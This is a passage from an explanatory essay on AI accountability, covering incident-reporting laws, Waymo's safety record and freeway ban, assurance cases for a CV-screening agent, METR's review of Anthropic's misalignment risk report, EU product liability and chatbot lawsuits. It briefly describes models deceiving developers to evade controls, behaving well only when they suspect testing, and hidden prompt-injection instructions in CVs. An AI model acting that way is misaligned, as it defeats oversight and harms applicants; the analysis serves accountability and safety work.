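| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days, ten for a death, two for disrupted infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of such models with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours |

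*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) gives the revenue threshold for New York. California uses the same figure to decide which developers must publish a safety framework, but its reporting deadline also applies to smaller developers. The two laws therefore cover a few companies that train the largest models. They don't cover the screening company, but they may cover its supplier.

They also concern different events. California's list includes death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A model that ranks women too low would not be a reportable incident. California keeps the reports confidential, so the screening company's contract should require its supplier to tell the company about any incident that affects it.

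New York requires a report within three days and California within 15. The shorter deadline matters if other developers or the police can still limit the damage, but a report after three days will contain less analysis and more mistakes. Neither deadline makes a developer discover an incident sooner. Anthropic took about seven months to find its model's January break-in, a far longer delay than the 12 days between the two deadlines.

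Kwon and Casper point out that neither state law defines which changes to a system require an updated disclosure between regular reports, and neither provides for independent verification. A developer could change a model every week and leave the state with a description that is months out of date.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe

Driverless cars offer the best evidence on what monitoring after release can achieve. Their operators must report crashes to the US government, and decades of statistics show how often human drivers crash. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far the cars would have to drive to prove that they are at least as safe as human drivers. If the cars cause no deaths, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that their death rate per mile is no higher than 3 divided by the miles driven. Human drivers in the United States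 had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

Injuries are much more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without one would be enough. But to estimate its cars' fatality rate to within 20%, rather than only show that it is below a limit, a company has to observe about 96 deaths. At human drivers' fatality rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

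Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't prove safety by test-driving before release, and that regulation should adapt as evidence arrives. For rare harms, much of the evidence can come only from real use, which is a strong argument for releasing a system gradually.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crashes with those expected of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are approximate, calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo publishes.

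| Crashes involving | Human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,020 | 180 | 82% |
| An airbag deployment | 440 | 80 | 82% |
| A serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

These differences are far too large to be due to chance. They also don't depend on Waymo's most debatable assumption, that police never hear about 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. Without adjusting for those unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

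An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covering about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, also found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). In Austin, Waymo's rate was higher than that of human drivers. Waymo's figures up to June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes there, but they cover a later period and more serious crashes.

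The analysis can therefore show whether Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than average drivers on city streets where they operate, but not whether they cause fewer deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 95% confidence would require 275 million miles without a death, and the analysis covers slightly less than that. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and at the national rate for human drivers, about three people would die over the distance covered. Waymo itself says that it has too few miles to report on deaths separately.

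The comparison also leaves out freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively little. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars use only urban roads the company has mapped beforehand.

Waymo also combines the results of all its software versions, which gives it more data but can hide a bad update. Suppose a new version doubled the rate of injury crashes from 0.67 to 1.34 per million miles. Over ten million miles, which its cars drive in a matter of weeks, the company would expect about 13 such crashes instead of seven, enough to raise an alarm roughly 70% of the time. But if the rate of serious injuries doubled, from about one per 100 million miles to two, the change could go unnoticed for years.

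### The withdrawal from freeways

Waymo opened freeway rides to the public in late 2025 and paused them in May 2026, according to Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026). Its cars had driven past ramp-closure signs and into active construction zones. Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts Freeway Rides After Crackdown by California DMV* (2026) reports that federal regulators cited 13 cases in Phoenix and San Francisco in April and May alone. In June the company recalled thousands of cars to correct their software. The cars returned to freeways in July with the updated software.

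On 5 November, three of Waymo's driverless cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars holding back traffic on Interstate 280. Footage shows an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

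Waymo says the encounters on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries, which is why crash statistics, however good, gave no warning. The lack of collisions is also weak evidence that the cars were safe, because 13 incursions without a collision are compatible with a collision in as many as one in five. Both regulators acted on near misses, but Article 73 of the AI Act wouldn't require a provider to report a comparable one, because it defines a serious incident by the resulting harm or breach.

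The screening company should count its near misses, such as false statements that recruiters remove before an email goes out. If removals double, the system has gotten worse, even if no applicant has received a false email.

The July return also shows that a software update alone is little proof that a problem has been fixed. The DMV said the November incursions happened despite corrective actions after similar incidents on 18 May. It will lift the ban only when Waymo demonstrates that its corrections work. This is a better condition than a fixed suspension, which could end with the problem still unfixed.

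Waymo sensibly withdrew its cars only from the roads where they had failed and kept them on city streets, where they make over half a million trips a week. It still tests on freeways outside California with a trained person at the wheel. Similarly, the screening company could withdraw the ranking for vacancies that attract many applicants with foreign qualifications and keep it for the rest.

### What monitoring can't reach

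Waymo can pause its cars because it operates them, but a developer that publishes a model's weights has no such control. People run copies on their own computers, which send the developer no logs, and the developer can't install a correction or withdraw a copy. It can publish a safer version, but the old one keeps circulating, and people who removed the safeguards on purpose have no reason to update. The developer can still read public reports of misuse and study modified copies that others share. These sources can show that a kind of misuse occurs, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many copies are in use. The developer therefore has to do most of its testing before release, when it can still decide not to publish.

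Even a company that runs its own system sees only part of how the system is used. An employer could export the screening company's rankings to a spreadsheet and consult them a year later to decide whom to dismiss. The log would record only the export. The company can forbid this use in the contract and limit exports, but neither lets it detect a manager who copies the list by hand.

Authorities have less information than developers do. Kwon and Casper examine AI systems that companies use only internally, such as to write code or speed up research. These systems often have fewer safeguards and wider access than the versions on sale, and they change continuously, without releases that could prompt a new test. No outside customers can complain about them, and no independent researchers can test them. Both state laws require developers to send quarterly summaries of their internal use, but the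 state can't check from outside whether a summary leaves out a system.

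## Stating what is promised and who answers for it

Sales staff at the screening company will want to turn its test results into short promises. They might tell employers that the system "cannot discriminate", is "always under human control" and "will never email without approval". No test could support the first two promises. The third is nearly true, because ordinary code enforces most of it.

### Three promises rewritten

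Zhao proposes settling four things before anyone looks at a record: the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would decide it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. "Our agent is safe" does not qualify, because nobody can name the record that would refute it. A well-formed claim can still be undecidable if a record is lost, and Zhao wants auditors to report it as undecidable and name what is missing.

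"Cannot discriminate" needs the most work. Suppose the company has corrected the bias in its paired tests and run 1,000 new CVs. It could then write:

> In March 2028 we tested version 4.2.1 with 1,000 CVs, each once under a man's name and once under a woman's. The name changed the shortlist result for 36 CVs, 19 times in the man's favour and 17 times in the woman's. The test could have missed a real advantage of up to 1.4 percentage points for men or 1.0 for women. Each employer receives its impact ratio by sex every month. We have not tested for disability or religion. The CV test cannot detect criteria, such as unbroken employment, that put one group at a disadvantage.

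The range in the third sentence is calculated from the counts. The net advantage to men is 2 in 1,000, or 0.2 points. The typical error from chance is √36 in 1,000, or 0.6 points, and statisticians allow about twice that in each direction.

"Always under human control" mixes powers that the software gives recruiters with attention that it can't give them. A better version separates the two:

> A recruiter can override any ranking and can stop the system for their own employer's vacancies. In all 300 rehearsals, the agent stopped within 30 seconds and at most seven more emails went out. Before release, recruiters who spent three minutes on each application caught 140 of 200 planted errors and wrongly overrode 3% of sound rankings. Recruiters who spend less time will probably catch fewer errors.

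The last sentence tells the employer what it has to contribute.

"Will never email without approval" is false as it stands, because confirmations and interview bookings go out without prior approval. The company can keep the absolute wording for rejections:

> The system cannot send a rejection email unless a recruiter has approved its exact text. Our mail tool blocks unapproved rejections, and we test this before every release. Confirmations of receipt and interview bookings need no prior approval. An approval does not show that the recruiter read the application.

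This holds only if code decides which emails count as rejections. If the model labels its own emails, it could send a rejection labelled as a confirmation. The company can prevent this by using fixed text for every email that needs no approval. An employer can then check the promise each month against its own recruiters' approvals and the mail provider's records.

"No rejection without a recruiter's approval" is true and short enough for a brochure. That partly answers a sales manager who might object that no buyer reads a paragraph of conditions when a competitor offers four words. The other two claims are harder to shorten, and both go out of date when the supplier replaces the model.

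### Assurance cases

An assurance case sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the argument that connects them. Britain began requiring these documents, which it calls safety cases, for offshore oil installations after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion killed 167 people. Companies often publish a claim and test results but leave out the argument.

Suppose the screening company claims that hidden instructions in CVs win about two undeserved interviews a month at most.

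| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | Hidden instructions win about two undeserved interviews a month at most |
| Argument | About 100 of 10,000 applicants hide instructions. The system resists 95% of these, so five gain rank. Recruiters catch 70% of the five, which leaves 1.5 |
| Evidence | The log of CVs with hidden text, the test with 500 such CVs, and the test with planted errors |
| Assumptions | Real applicants write no better instructions than the testers did, and recruiters catch these errors as often as planted ones |

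If a wording that works half the time spreads online, 50 applicants gain rank and about 15 win interviews, even though every test result in the table is still accurate. The log also counts only the hidden text that the code found. Writing the case down lets a reader find these weaknesses but doesn't remove them.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors. The people who prepared it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, because it had flown for decades. Someone trying to find flaws will therefore review a safety case better than someone who needs it finished.

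### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) contains an unusually ambitious assurance case about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The assurance case includes eight claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, followed by a list of limitations.

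Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about, and gives four arguments for this. Each argument supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", so the stronger conclusion depends on the arguments not failing for the same reason. If a model behaved well whenever it suspected it was being tested, more than one of them could fail.

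Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this case for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but for different reasons. They relied mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. That makes the conclusion less durable, because capabilities grow with each new model.

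They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This criticism is serious because a finding of low risk is little evidence if the method would probably produce the same finding when the risk was high.

The reviewers worked only from an internal version of the report. It included examples missing from the public version, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it appeared. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions after Anthropic commented.

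METR then gained far more access for an assessment of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, but it could publish less of what it saw. According to the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold information that could help competitors. METR had secured the right to reveal that redactions had taken place, so readers at least know how much they have to take on trust. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

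Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that outsiders can yet verify much in this field. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly prove false, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Readers may disagree, for example, about what incident would refute a claim that risk is "low". The screening company's claims are much easier to check, because an employer's auditor could ask for the 1,000 paired CVs, run them again and count the results.

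Reviewers also need evidence that a safeguard is switched on. The Next Web notes that Anthropic disclosed in the same report that its filters against help with biological weapons had not run on a set of contractors' chats for about eleven months. Tests of the filters' accuracy could not have revealed this, but comparing the number of chats with the number of filter decisions each day would have.

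### Who answers to a rejected applicant

Suppose a qualified woman in the EU loses an interview because the ranking marks candidates down for career breaks. She can sue the employer under discrimination law, and lack of intent is not a defence. The employer may then claim against the screening company under their contract, and a brochure with the words "cannot discriminate" would be useful evidence. An authority can fine the company under the AI Act, but the woman receives none of the fine.

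In the United States, job applicants have tried to hold the software company responsible. Derek Mobley sued Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers. In July 2024 a federal judge in California accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, meaning someone who acts on their behalf. In May 2025 the judge let age discrimination claims proceed as a nationwide collective action. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated, but a company that ranks applicants for 40 employers may be sued as well as the employers.

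### Liability without fault in the EU

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products first placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 brought this date forward by a day.) The older directive still governs earlier products. The new directive expressly includes software, and its preamble extends this to software that customers use over the internet. Liability doesn't depend on fault, and the preamble to the original proposal, in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, applies this principle to software too.

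A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, so an exaggerated promise can raise the standard the product has to meet.

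Only natural persons can claim compensation under the Directive, and only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. This excludes much of what can go wrong with the systems described so far. The table assumes that each event happened in the EU and involved a product new enough to fall under the Directive.

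| Event | Damage covered? |
|---|---|
| A biased ranking costs a woman an interview | No, unless she suffers a medically recognised psychological injury |
| A coding agent deletes a company's bookings | No, because the claimant is a company and the data is professional |
| An email agent deletes someone's private messages | Yes, unless the agent is free open-source software supplied outside a business |
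| A driverless car injures a pedestrian | Yes |
| A chatbot contributes to a user's suicide | Yes, if the family can establish a defect and a causal link |

The Commission knew about the gap for discrimination. In 2022 it proposed a separate AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for victims of discriminatory systems to obtain evidence, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The serious harm that the screening company is most likely to cause therefore still falls under discrimination law, which is mostly national, and the applicant may struggle under that law to find out how the ranking worked.

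Where the Directive does apply, Article 9 helps with that problem. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant does not disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned or did not meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered.

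Another presumption is particularly relevant to AI. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, a claimant who shows that it is likely can have the court presume it. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions, but needs evidence to do so. People generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and the right to compensation expires ten years after the product reached the market. A developer that deletes its logs after six months may therefore lack the evidence it needs when a claim arrives.

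#### The state-of-the-art defence and updates

A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge. This defence is narrow because it depends on what anyone could have known, even if most companies hadn't read the research. The AI Act instead uses accepted good practice as its standard.

The defence also covers only defects that nobody could discover, which excludes many weaknesses of language models, such as prompt injection, that are well known but have no complete fix. A developer can still argue that a product vulnerable to prompt injection isn't defective, because people aren't entitled to expect complete resistance, and an honest statement of the failure rate would support that argument. Member states may also remove the defence, but new measures that do so must be limited to specific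 categories of product and justified by the public interest.

Manufacturers of ordinary goods can usually defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. The European Union removed this defence for defects caused by software, updates or a lack of safety updates, where these are within the manufacturer's control. A company that runs its product on its own servers keeps that control, so it is liable for a bad update in the fifth year as it would be for a fault on the first day. Releasing a better version does not by itself make the earlier one defective, so manufacturers have no legal reason to avoid improving their products.

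The supplier of a defective language model can be liable alongside the company that built it into a product, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. The two can then divide the cost between themselves. A contract cannot exclude liability towards the victim, and a third party's mistake does not reduce it. The manufacturer of a medical system would therefore still owe an injured patient full compensation if a careless doctor had approved the system's defective advice.

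### Chatbot lawsuits in the United States

American families have begun to bring similar claims under state law. In a design-defect claim, the plaintiff argues that a company could have designed its product more safely. Chatbot companies have replied that a chatbot isn't a product, that its output is protected speech, and that the user's own act caused the harm.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested the first two replies. Megan Garcia sued in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had used the company's companion chatbots heavily. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of the claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. In January 2026 Character Technologies and its co-defendant, Google, agreed to settle with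 Garcia and several other families. No jury decided whether the app was defective, and the ruling is only one trial court's view of whether the claims could proceed.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicide. In November, OpenAI answered that he had broken its terms of use and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A behavioural limit can work that often and still fail the person it should protect. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, which will make it harder to argue that the weakness was unforeseeable.

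Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents plaintiffs, announced three further suits against OpenAI in October, one over the death of a 15-year-old. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the group and its co-counsel had already filed a dozen in California, and that the state's courts have joined many of them into one coordinated proceeding. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a separate suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

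Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. Bernard and Hendrix write that their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety. The complaints cite, among other things, the age rating OpenAI gave its app and an unfulfilled pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety. These remain allegations, but a claim of this kind can succeed without proof of a defective design if the company said something about safety that it couldn't support. A developer that states its failure rates honestly is less exposed to such claims.

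### Can anyone owe the impossible?

One objection to strict duties is that nobody can be obliged to do what they are unable to do, which philosophers often summarise as "ought implies can". No developer can build a language model that never writes a false sentence, so it seems that no developer can have a duty to sell a screening system whose emails are always true.

That conclusion is correct, but it doesn't follow that the developer may sell a system whose emails are sometimes false. A surgeon who can't perform an operation safely has no duty to perform it well, but has a duty not to begin. The EU's ban on sexual images works this way, since a provider that can't supply adequate safeguards may not sell the tool. A company can always comply with such a duty by keeping its product off the market.

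Declining to release a system can also do harm. If tired recruiters would otherwise skim 10,000 applications and make more mistakes than the system does, demanding perfection leaves applicants worse off. The reasonable duty is to withhold the system until its remaining failures are acceptable compared with the realistic alternative, and then to disclose them. A harmful product doesn't become acceptable because a less careful rival will release it anyway, as companies sometimes argue. A rival's release may reduce the good that holding back does, but a company with sales to gain is a poor judge of whether that release will happen.

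"Ought implies can" is also a weaker objection to liability than to blame. The Product Liability Directive makes a manufacturer pay for some harms it took all reasonable care to prevent. To order payment, a court has to find only that the company should bear the loss instead of the injured person, not that the company did anything wrong. The reason for placing the loss on the company is that it chose to sell the product and can insure itself.

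### What engineers can change

Only whoever controls a release can decide against it, and that is rarely an engineer. In *It's about power* (2023), David Gray Widder and colleagues studied what engineers think they can do about their ethical concerns, drawing on 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even engineers in fairly strong positions often lacked the power to resolve them. Their employers' incentives and their own fear of losing their jobs limited what they did. Widder and colleagues conclude that engineers need collective power more than help with spotting problems.

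Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for another 2023 study, *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*. Because they built only one module of a larger product, many thought the people before or after them should answer the questions in responsible-AI guidelines. In the screening company, the engineer who connects the language model might assume that the supplier has tested it for bias, while the supplier assumes that its customers will. Interviews can't show how common this is, but the study suggests a simple remedy, which is to name one person as responsible for each test.

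That remedy risks creating what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described in 2019 as a "moral crumple zone", in which a person who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, whereas this one protects the technology and the company behind it at the expense of the nearest operator. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators received much of the blame even though an indicator light had led them to believe that a stuck-open valve had closed.

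Responsibility for the death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 is less clear-cut. A self-driving Uber test car failed to recognise her in time as she crossed the road with a bicycle, and Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's own software was in control. Federal investigators found that the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at a phone, and they criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly responsible, but that doesn't reduce Uber's responsibility, because Uber had designed a job in which a person had to watch a machine for hours when it seldom needed help.

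A recruiter with 60 rejections to approve before lunch and an engineer who is the only person named next to the 95% threshold are in a similar position. The company can protect both by recording what they asked for as well as what they signed. If the engineer wanted 3,000 test CVs and a manager allowed 500, the record should include both numbers and the manager's name.

### Professional codes and protection for those who report

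The Association for Computing Machinery and the IEEE Computer Society, two professional bodies, adopted a software engineering code in 1999. It tells engineers to approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe and has passed appropriate tests. The Association's 2018 code of ethics adds a duty to report signs of risk and says whistleblowing may be necessary if leaders do nothing.

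These codes have little force. Most software engineers need no licence, so a professional body can expel members but can't stop them from working. In a 2018 experiment, Andrew McNamara and colleagues gave 63 students and 105 professional developers a series of ethical dilemmas. Telling participants to consider the Association's code had no observable effect on their decisions. However, answering a questionnaire is different from refusing a manager's request. An engineer who does refuse can at least cite the code as a standard that colleagues recognise.

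Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. An engineer with reasonable grounds to believe a report is true is protected whether they make it to the employer or directly to an authority. If the employer then dismisses or demotes the engineer, it must prove it had another reason. An engineer who goes to the press is protected only under stricter conditions, such as when an authority has failed to act or the danger is imminent.

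This protection has a gap until December 2027, when the high-risk rules start to apply. Before then, an engineer who finds that nobody tested the ranking for bias can't report a breach of those rules. The whistleblower directive covers data protection, but it covers discrimination at work only where a country has extended it, so the engineer should get legal advice before reporting outside the company.

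California's SB 53 protects frontier developers' employees whose jobs involve managing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. SB 53 would not protect an engineer at the screening company, although California's general labour law protects employees who report suspected violations of other laws to an authority.

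### What to ask of an engineer and what only of a company

Engineers can reasonably be expected to do what is in their power. That includes reporting test results accurately, giving a written warning to someone who can act, and refusing to sign a statement they believe is false. Hiding a failed test from an auditor is wrong even on a manager's orders. It is harder to demand that engineers report to an authority, because they may lose their income or visa, but the case for it is stronger when the harm is greater and the law protects them better. A chief engineer who sets the release date has a greater duty than a new colleague, because the chief engineer can delay the release.

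Only the company can decide to release or withdraw the system, pay for 3,000 tests instead of 500, and compensate the people it harms. It can't pass these duties to an engineer by asking them to certify that the product is safe. If the marketing department changes "95% of test CVs with hidden instructions gained nothing" to "cannot be manipulated" in a brochure, the engineer who ran the test should object in writing. The company has to correct the brochure, and it answers to its customers if it doesn't.
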